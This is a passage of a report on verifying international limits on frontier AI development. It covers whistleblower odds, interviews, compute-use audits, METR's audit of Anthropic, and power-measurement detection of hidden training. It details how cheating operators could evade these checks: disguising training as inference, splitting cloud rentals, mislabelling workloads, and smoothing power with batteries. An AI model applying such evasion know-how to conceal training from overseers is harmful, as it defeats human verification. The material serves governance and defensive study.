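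Companies such as TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, so visits would have to be limited to those most likely to know something. A prover might then leave the best-informed people off the list. The verifier can compare the list with publications and social media, and question visitors to see whether they know the jobs they supposedly do. Any impostor the prover sends is another person who could report the deception.

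Some employees have evidence of a violation without realising it. An engineer who used 5,000 chips in March has no reason to be suspicious unless she learns that her employer declared them idle that month. The RAND paper suggests a way to show her the declaration without showing it to the verifier. The prover puts the relevant claims, such as training code and the division of chips between projects, on an ordinary computer. She reads them while a representative of each side watches her, but neither can see the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, a short fingerprint of the files, to confirm that she saw the same declaration the prover submitted elsewhere. She can then tell the verifier whether the declaration matches what she knows.

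Interviews can work even when employees do not want to report anything. The interviewer asks several people about the same project and looks for contradictions. Accomplices can rehearse a story, but they may struggle to keep it consistent when asked about details they did not prepare.

### The chance that somebody reports

If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of n such people reports it is 0.98ⁿ. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real figure for AI projects.

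| Insiders | Chance of at least one report | Chance of a violation if nobody reports, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 8% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.4% |

The last column shows how much a verifier can learn from silence. If it initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a violation, hearing nothing should almost eliminate the suspicion when the violation would need 200 insiders, but barely change it when the violation would need only ten.

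Reports and interviews are best suited to claims that many people would have to lie about if they were false, such as "we have no secret cluster of 100,000 chips". They offer much less support for a claim about the exact data used in one training run. A very small undeclared addition would make that claim false, and a handful of engineers might be enough to slip it in. Hundreds of colleagues who didn't know about the addition could then sincerely confirm the declaration, so interviewing more of them wouldn't help.

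### Loyalty, secrecy and fear

The calculation assumes that insiders decide independently whether to report. A state planning to cheat would try to prevent that, starting with whom it hires. If screening for loyalty cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, 200 insiders give only an 18 per cent chance of a report, the same as ten unscreened ones. Getting back to 98 per cent would take about 4,000 screened insiders. The state can also divide up the work so that 200 people contribute but only ten understand what they are contributing to.

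Fear undermines the calculation most, because it can silence everyone at once. Suppose there is an even chance that surveillance frightens all the insiders into silence, and that otherwise each has a 4 per cent chance of reporting. Each insider's average chance of reporting is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from 200 insiders falls from 98 to 50 per cent. Adding more insiders cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

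The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how far a state can go to protect a secret. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, it employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked the background of each. If each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project to an outside verifier, about 2,580 would have done so. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), the project's official history records many breaches of secrecy, roughly one for every 86 people on the peak staff. But security officers usually let the employees responsible off with a reprimand and a warning, which suggests that most had been careless rather than disloyal. The history attributes the secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers rather than to the threat of punishment.

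Scher and colleagues hope that the staff of a secret AI project would feel differently, since people close to such a project may themselves fear what it could produce. That is plausible for some researchers, but a state would try not to hire them.

A state that wants to hide frontier AI development has few researchers to choose from. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. The state can pick loyal guards from millions of candidates, but it may have to accept some researchers whose loyalty it doubts. If dozens of well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, a verifier that tracked their employment could notice.

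Automation may make a secret project easier to hide, because fewer people who could report it are needed as AI systems take over research and engineering. Baker and colleagues expect some human managers, builders and maintenance staff to remain. They also suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A prover could remove that training, but the people who did so would be additional witnesses.

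### Intelligence services

Intelligence services can look for violations that no employee reports. They recruit sources, intercept communications and follow payments, which may reveal that someone is renting chips or hiring researchers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national services rather than through its own work. For example, intelligence from member states helped it investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production.

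Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. Smaller sites also have fewer potential human sources. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such sites employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces, and that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

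AI could make spying easier in some ways and harder in others. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but produce so much disinformation and noise that human sources become more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could adapt crime-prediction software to guess where an intelligence officer will next operate.

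Intelligence services also often cannot show their evidence without exposing their sources, so other countries have to take their word. An inspection can produce evidence that everyone can see. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a "challenge inspection", and would face at most 20 of these a year. However, the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so any council member could block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right to inspections, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no country has ever used it.

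### Checking a ban on research

Some proposed agreements would ban research into better AI methods as well as large training runs, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help check such a ban and sorts them by target:

- Eight are for finding or preventing covert projects, with whistleblowers as the first priority.
- Twelve are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, starting with AI tools that search their code for banned research.
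- Five check what declared chips are doing.
- Three try to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading, which is prevention more than verification.

Seven of the 28 methods depend at least partly on what insiders say or do. Six are aimed at covert projects: whistleblowing, two kinds of intelligence gathering, interviews, lie detection and sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. In the seventh, several employees from different divisions of a declared organisation sign a statement that it is doing no banned research. Scher thinks this would be cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

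Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services are probably the best means of detecting covert projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks, which can search far more code than a human auditor and need not reveal it to anyone.

Small experiments are the hardest to catch. Scher cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s fit in a single server and would finish that many operations in less than a week at 40 per cent of peak speed. The draft treaty would let someone keep 16 H100s outside a declared site. One researcher could run the experiment alone, leaving no colleague to report it.

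The researcher would still have to show that the idea works at scale. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious development tends to require more chips and often more people. If the cheat then does a large run on a monitored cluster, inspectors can check the training code for unpublished and undeclared methods. They would miss the method if the cheat used it only on hidden chips.

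A ban might also reduce the number of people to watch. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level once such research became a crime, though he calls the figure speculative.

### False reports, trade secrets and abuse

Rewards encourage reports, including false ones. The US financial regulator, the SEC, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues would discourage invented claims by paying only when independent evidence confirms a report. Inspectors can confirm a report of a hidden building by visiting it, but a claim about a few files in a training run is hard to confirm, so the informant might go unpaid and the accused might never clear its name. Scher and colleagues also see a political objection, which is that a government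 may regard rewards as paying its citizens to betray it.

Employees would also make honest mistakes. If each employee of a compliant organisation had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of mistakenly reporting a violation, an organisation with 200 staff would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false report each year. A verifier covering 50 such organisations would receive false reports about nine of them per year on average. It could investigate nine leads, but it would lose the parties' trust if it treated each as proof.

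Trade secrets are hard to protect in an interview because some of the most valuable ones are short enough to say aloud. The RAND paper's main safeguard is an agreed list of questions. Employees could describe a suspected violation but could not hand over models, data or code, except through technology that keeps them confidential. They could also tell their employer if the verifier pressed them for anything else. However, if employers are allowed to ask what the verifier said, they might also ask what the employee answered.

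Interviews raise a similar conflict over who should be present. Scher and colleagues would allow the researcher's home state to oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but a frightened employee is unlikely to accuse a government whose representative is listening. *Mechanisms* recommends neutral locations and guarantees of safety. The draft treaty would also grant asylum to whistleblowers and their families and void any employment contract that forbids them to report. A verification regime could keep the state's observer in formal interviews but let employees make their routine visits to the verifier's office alone.

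Specialists disagree most openly about lie detectors. *Plan A*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours speeding up their development. Baker and colleagues accept that a reliable detector would make interviews much stronger, but decline to recommend the research because governments could abuse it. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all staff, although scientists have not established that today's polygraphs work for screening. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could prompt a useful investigation. But a test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest people would put ten out of 200 innocent employees under suspicion, possibly in a country where that is dangerous.

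## Auditing companies' records of how compute is used

An employee may know that a secret project exists but rarely knows what share of the company's chips it used. To find that share, an auditor needs the company's records. The software that assigns jobs to chips can log which job ran, on how many chips and for how long. An audit has to turn a huge number of these entries into one claim, such as "20 per cent of our compute went to making models more capable", and give outsiders a reason to believe it.

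*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure for auditing these records. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *Plan A*, published it in November 2026. Each AI company would publish a breakdown of how it uses its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check it. Companies could then slow down credibly by moving chips from research to other uses, such as serving customers. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on compute for making models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

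### From log entries to a percentage

The procedure starts with a database that accounts for every chip-hour the company uses. For a research job, the entry lists the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It also links the job to any AI agent that launched it and to any jobs it launched in turn, so an auditor can trace a training run back to the coding assistant that started it. For customer traffic, the entry lists the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trains on that text.

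Some customers' contracts forbid the company from keeping their conversations, so the log has no transcripts for them. An auditor can see that such an account used a particular model heavily, but not what it used the model for. If the company ran its own research through such an account, the entries would look like ordinary customer traffic.

The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to label each workload according to whether it helps make models more capable. Dean and Larsen define this category broadly, to include experiments to improve algorithms and data, training runs for more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work. It also includes work that improves both capability and safety. For example, training a model to follow safety rules more reliably may make it better at following instructions in general, in which case it would count as capabilities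 work. They concede that many edge cases remain, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the compute outside the category to make models much more capable.

Chips differ in speed, so the company has to convert its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The ratio it chooses can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 100,000 newer chips for research. Research takes half of the chip-hours, but it takes 67 per cent of the compute if a newer chip counts as two H100s, and 71 per cent if it counts as 2.5. Both ratios could be defensible, because a new chip may speed up some kinds of work more than others. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

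Even the converted figure measures how long the chips were busy, not how much computation they did. If a research team raises its chips from 40 to 50 per cent of peak speed, it gets a quarter more computation from the same chip-hours, but its share in the breakdown stays the same.

### Sampling and reconciling

Auditors can't read every entry, so they have to work from samples. Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe perhaps 30 research projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time. If readers could recognise only half of the mislabelled projects from their descriptions, the chance of catching one would fall to 79 per cent. If 1 per cent of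 the compute was mislabelled, the sample would include a mislabelled project only 26 per cent of the time.

Measuring how common mislabelling is takes a much larger sample than discovering it. An auditor who found three mislabelled projects among the 30 could conclude only that the true share was probably between 2 and 27 per cent.

The auditor also has to check that the logged use and idle time add up to the company's total capacity. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. Suppose its log accounts for 31.2 million. The other 2.4 million should be idle time, which includes breakdowns, spare chips and new racks not yet in use. If maintenance records explain only 1.4 million of them, 1 million chip-hours are missing, equivalent to about 3,000 chips running for the whole two weeks.

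This check works only if the figure of 100,000 is right. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore divides the audit into two tasks. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed breakdown, and that the company is using no other compute. Logs cannot help with the second task, because a company that hides a cluster will also leave that cluster's jobs out of its logs. For that, auditors need purchase records, rental contracts and inspections of the chips.

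Even an honest company may be unsure what to include in its total compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this capacity belongs to the developer, which may be unable to switch it to research. The two developers have also accounted for it differently. Anthropic pays for the capacity and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked only 20 per cent. Suppose a developer uses 30,000 chips for capabilities work and 70,000 for other purposes, while a cloud partner uses another 50,000 to serve the developer's models. Capabilities work takes 20 per cent of the total if the partner's chips count and 30 per cent if they don't.

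Once the auditor has settled these questions, the company can publish its shares. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Research into more capable models | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
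| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows together give the headline claim, which is 66 per cent at full speed and 20 per cent after the slowdown. This share does not measure the absolute amount of capabilities work, which would double if the company doubled its chips and kept the share at 20 per cent.

### What an error of 6 per cent would allow

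Dean and Larsen judge their basic version "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown". A slowdown creates pressure to cheat. A company that publishes its compute shares only for openness gains little by falsifying them, but one that must keep its research compute below a cap can do more research by moving jobs to another category.

Dean and Larsen list at least seven ways to defeat the audit. Two of the most worrying don't require anyone to lie deliberately. A company can do research on compute outside its own clusters, for example by using a competitor's public model, or it can misclassify capabilities work. Staff who want their projects approved may learn which descriptions get a harmless label. Dean and Larsen propose that each report explicitly state that the company is doing neither, so that anyone who signs it has to find out whether that is true.

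They also want false reports to carry a penalty. Companies could start by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later, they could include the figures in their financial statements, where misreporting brings real liability. Executives might still lie, and employees might conspire without their leaders knowing, but a chief executive who is liable for a number has a good reason to check it.

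Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a forecast, not a measured error rate. The measures have to strengthen both of Lifland's tasks. To show that logged jobs really took place, an auditor can rerun a sample of them or compare the log with physical measurements of the chips at work. To look for missing compute, the auditor can compare the log with invoices and chip counts.

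The summary of the result does not specify what the 6 per cent is a share of. It is most naturally read as a share of all the company's compute, because every other figure in the published breakdown is a share of that total. On this reading, a company with 1 million chips could misstate the use of 60,000. If each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second (half the figure used earlier for an H100) and averages 40 per cent of that, the 60,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. They would pass a limit of 10^26 in 48 days, and MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 in less than 12 hours.

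The 6 per cent could instead be a share of the capabilities compute alone. If that compute is 20 per cent of the total, the same operator could misstate the use of only 12,000 chips, which would take about eight months to perform 10^26 operations. A misstatement of that size is still far too large for a rule about individual training runs.

The error matters less for a claim about a large change. If a company says that it has cut capabilities work from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, the cut is still deep even if the figures are off by six percentage points. But a company that reports exactly 15 per cent under a 15 per cent cap might really be using 21 per cent, or two-fifths more than the rule allows. To show that it was within the cap, it would have to report 9 per cent or less. A regulator could write that margin into the rule, but honest companies would then have to slow down more than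 the cap requires.

A simpler rule would be easier to audit. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Auditors would no longer have to separate safety research from capabilities research, but they would still have to distinguish inference from training and find out whether a company was using its models' outputs to prepare the next training run.

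### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in California that tests frontier models, audited Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much faster the company was improving its models than before, and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR was not trying to measure the share of compute that went to research, but the audit still shows what a cooperative company will let an outsider see and how precise an answer the outsider can give.

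METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data covered both released and unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

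METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

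The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

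Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

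Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

By reading the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR learned things that outsiders could not have found out alone. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading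 indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close to two the company's own estimate was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An audit that estimates a speedup of between 1.3 and 3 times can show that progress has probably accelerated, but not whether the speedup is above or below twofold.

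METR has also contradicted Anthropic more bluntly, finding that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were not detailed enough. This is good evidence that METR does not simply endorse what its host tells it. It is also a reason to base compute claims on logs of chip-hours rather than on employees' impressions.

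### The September accord and reports from cloud providers

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and the main American agreement on audits is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems or gaining unintended access to them.

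These commitments concern how the systems behave, so a company could keep both and never show an auditor its compute log. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors will have trouble keeping up even with behaviour. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not name any members.

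A government could get figures on compute from cloud providers instead of relying on the developer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim for a "know-your-customer" scheme, similar to banks' identity checks. A provider would establish who controls each large account. For billing, it already records the type and number of chips each customer rents. It can use these records to calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed, and it would notify the government once that figure passed a threshold.

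Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days could just reach it at peak speed, so the provider would have to send a notice. The provider could do this without reading any code or data, but the notice would not show whether the customer had trained a model or served one. An auditor could then check the developer's log for the rental's 14.4 million chip-hours, and the developer would have to explain any that were missing.

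The customer could try to avoid the notice by renting 5,000 chips from each of four providers, none of which would see more than about a quarter of the threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, examines this kind of evasion, in which a developer splits or modifies its workloads to escape regulation. It derives a detection method from what cloud providers could realistically observe and concludes that the method would probably work. If the work is spread across several companies, though, someone has to combine their records, and a government that receives only the notices above the threshold will not have those records.

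Cloud reports are also not an independent record when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google, for instance, rents out chips and trains its own models. An auditor of Google would need the chip manufacturer's delivery records or an inspection.

### Why a rival state cannot rely on the same audit

The UN brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among what UN experts think can be verified today or in the near future. This is reasonable for a company that opens its records to an auditor, at least to within a few percentage points. But METR's work depended on Anthropic's cooperation at every stage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

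A hostile government has more ways to cheat an audit than a company does. An American company that falsifies its compute total has to make it agree with the chip seller's invoices, the cloud provider's bills and the electricity supplier's meter readings. Other firms keep those records, and their staff would risk prosecution for someone else's benefit by altering them. A government that wants to hide a project can order domestic suppliers to change their records to match and promise not to prosecute anyone. It does not control foreign chip sellers' records, but those leave out domestic and smuggled chips. The penalties that Dean and Larsen rely on also do not apply, because a state will not punish an executive for signing a false report that it ordered.

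Confidentiality is also harder to arrange. Anthropic redacted evidence that could help competitors but let METR read it in private. It would be very unlikely to show that evidence to Chinese auditors. If only American auditors saw it, the Chinese government would have to trust their findings, and the US government would have to do the same when a Chinese firm audited a Chinese company. Publishing only the percentages would protect the secrets, but those figures are too coarse to verify compliance with detailed rules.

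Company audits would also leave a lot of compute unexamined. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A company that wanted to evade an audit might rent some of the rest through an intermediary. A government could requisition some of it for a secret project, while the well-known companies on its territory passed every audit honestly.

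A rival can still treat a company's log as a declaration. To test it, the rival needs evidence from a source other than the company's own software, such as measurements of the electricity the chips draw.

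## Measuring electricity to tell training from other work

The operator of an AI chip controls the software that reports what the chip is doing, but a verifier can clamp its own sensor around the cable that powers the chip. These sensors are cheap and engineers use them every day, so they count as low-tech. Researchers are still working out how to tell from the readings whether the chip is training a model. The main experiments date from 2026, and those with external sensors used one chip each.

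### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same three-part step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. The backward pass then calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Finally, the optimizer update changes the weights. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip was the clearest sign of training.

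In a large run, the chips also have to stop and exchange results after each backward pass. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the whole cycle at about a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of the cycle, and power falls by about 30 per cent for the rest. Because the chips do this in step, the whole building's power draw can rise and fall with them. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, the swings reached tens of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

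Inference has two phases with different power draws. Reading the user's prompt ("prefill") keeps the chip busy calculating. Writing the answer piece by piece ("decode") uses less power because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A server handles many requests at once, each at a different stage, so its power draw fluctuates without a regular rhythm.

### Two kinds of detector

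A classifier can learn these differences from labelled recordings of training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this with 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs on one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2 per cent using the power, temperature and similar readings that chips produce once a second, though a hostile operator could forge these readings.

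Both classifiers had trouble detecting training when the operator disguised it by mixing small training updates into a stream of real inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43 per cent of the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught between 48 and 88 per cent when the disguise was new to it, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule to detect the power dip from the optimizer update.

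A classifier of this kind could always miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. *Mechanisms* suggests recording the permitted work instead and flagging anything that differs from it. Kimpson (2026) tested this "signature check" in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* and found no earlier test of it with external sensors.

Kimpson clamped a coil around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded the coil's signal about 200,000 times a second. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current but not of a steady one, so it shows the pattern of the chip's activity but not its total power use.

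The detector takes five-second windows of this recording and reduces each to 25 numbers that describe its rhythm and frequencies. An algorithm called an isolation forest then repeatedly splits the windows of permitted work at random. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. The threshold is the score that 95 per cent of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work fall below. To avoid an alarm for every odd window, the monitor raises one only when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

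### What Kimpson found

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was prefill, decode and idling. The prohibited work was training, either in the open or under one of five disguises:

- alternating training with inference
- running the two side by side
- making the timing of the training steps irregular
- padding the steps
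- lowering the chip's power limit

The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, although it had never been shown any. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings that mixed inference with hidden episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. It detected all 188 episodes that were recorded in full. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

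These are very good results for a detector that needs no examples of cheating, but the test was easy in some respects. The disguises did not adapt to the detector or include the mixed-in updates that defeated the classifiers. The permitted inference came from a single model, whereas a real company may serve dozens. The margin was also thin, since the best-hidden training scored as low as 0.658 and the threshold, set at 0.629, could plausibly have been as high as 0.641.

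The detector also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. Kimpson tried several faulty ones.

| Recordings of permitted work | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode only | Caught, but alarms are often already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode only for learning, decode and idling for the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
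| Complete, but with 90 seconds of training added to the 28 minutes that set the threshold | Best-hidden run missed | Fewer windows flagged than before |

The verifier would soon notice the failure caused by the decode-only recording, but the last two failures give no obvious sign. In the third row, the detector has had no exposure to idling, so it gives idling high scores, which push up the threshold until training passes too. A verifier can discover this by running some known training, because the faulty detector flags only 0.17 per cent of it. That test would not expose the sabotage in the last row, where the detector still flags more than 99 per cent of undisguised training.

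Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recording, which is difficult because an inspector cannot see what a chip is calculating. They should also record on several days, because a detector based on a short recording from one day flagged 29 per cent of decode windows from other days.

Even a correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on for 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, and the monitor could not tell those programs from training. A company that launched a new product without recording it first might set off the same alarm as one that trained a forbidden model.

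### From one chip to 100,000

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 11,400 false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate.

The true number could be very different, because the rate is based on a single alarm. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 an hour across the data centre (a 95 per cent interval). The chip was also idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm occurred. It spent only 28 minutes on permitted inference. There were no alarms in those 28 minutes, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip, which would mean 630,000 an hour for 100,000 busy chips.

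For the whole site to have only one false alarm a day, each chip would have to average one every 274 years. Recording a single chip can't establish a rate that low, so the next experiment needs to record many chips for more hours.

A verifier could investigate less often by reacting only when many chips are in alarm at the same time. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, 11,400 false alarms an hour would mean about 32 of the 100,000 chips are in alarm at any moment. If the alarms were independent, that number would almost never pass 70, so a hidden training run on 1,000 chips would be obvious.

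An operator who cheated with only ten chips would rarely push the total above 70. Ten H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need 400 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only four years to reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24. Those ten chips would trigger alarms the whole time, so the verifier could also look for persistent alarms, though the operator could evade this check by repeatedly moving the work to other chips.

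The weak assumption here is that alarms from different chips are independent. A software update could change every chip's power pattern at once and trigger alarms across the entire site. Pooling those alarms would then make the false signal look stronger.

The alternative is to put one meter on the whole site and look for the shared beat of training. The beat grows in proportion to the number of chips working in step, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the beat stands out about 100 times more clearly than with one. Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

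In the paper's simulations, a detector that follows the beat as it speeds up and slows down caught at least 96 per cent of five-minute windows of undisguised training. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of windows without a large training run, or about three a day. Combining each day's windows cut false alarms to about one in a thousand days.

The best disguise tested was to vary the amount of work per training step enormously. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs within a day. In a small real experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 per cent more compute.

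These figures come from simulated power traces, and nobody has checked the simulated inference against a real data centre. Some work other than training also draws power in a regular pattern, for example on servers that only process prompts. An operator could hide training by installing batteries that charge and discharge in time with it, so that the meter shows a flat load. The verifier would then have to place its meter between the batteries and the servers. Grid operators want such smoothing anyway, so batteries would not be evidence of cheating.

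### Adding up the energy

A verifier can also use power meters for compute accounting, by checking whether the declared work explains all the electricity used. The verifier estimates how much power the declared work should need and compares that with the measured power. The uncertainty in this comparison limits how small a violation the verifier can detect.

Suppose the declared work at a site should draw 70 MW, and the verifier can predict this to within 3 per cent. A reading of 72.1 MW would not be suspicious, yet the extra 2.1 MW could run 1,750 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 10^24 operations in eight days and 10^26 in a little over two years.

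Baker and colleagues describe three versions of this check. The verifier can convert energy into operations, compare detailed power patterns, or use the meter only to count the hours that chips were active and check whether the declared work should have taken that long. The last version can make an honest developer look guilty. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed and the verifier assumes they could have reached 50 per cent, a fifth of the chip-hours will seem unaccounted for. The RAND paper suggests that the verifier could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency.

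Accuracy also depends on where the meters are placed. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also measure the electricity used by cooling and other equipment, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Measuring each chip separately gives a smaller error but would require millions of sensors across the industry.

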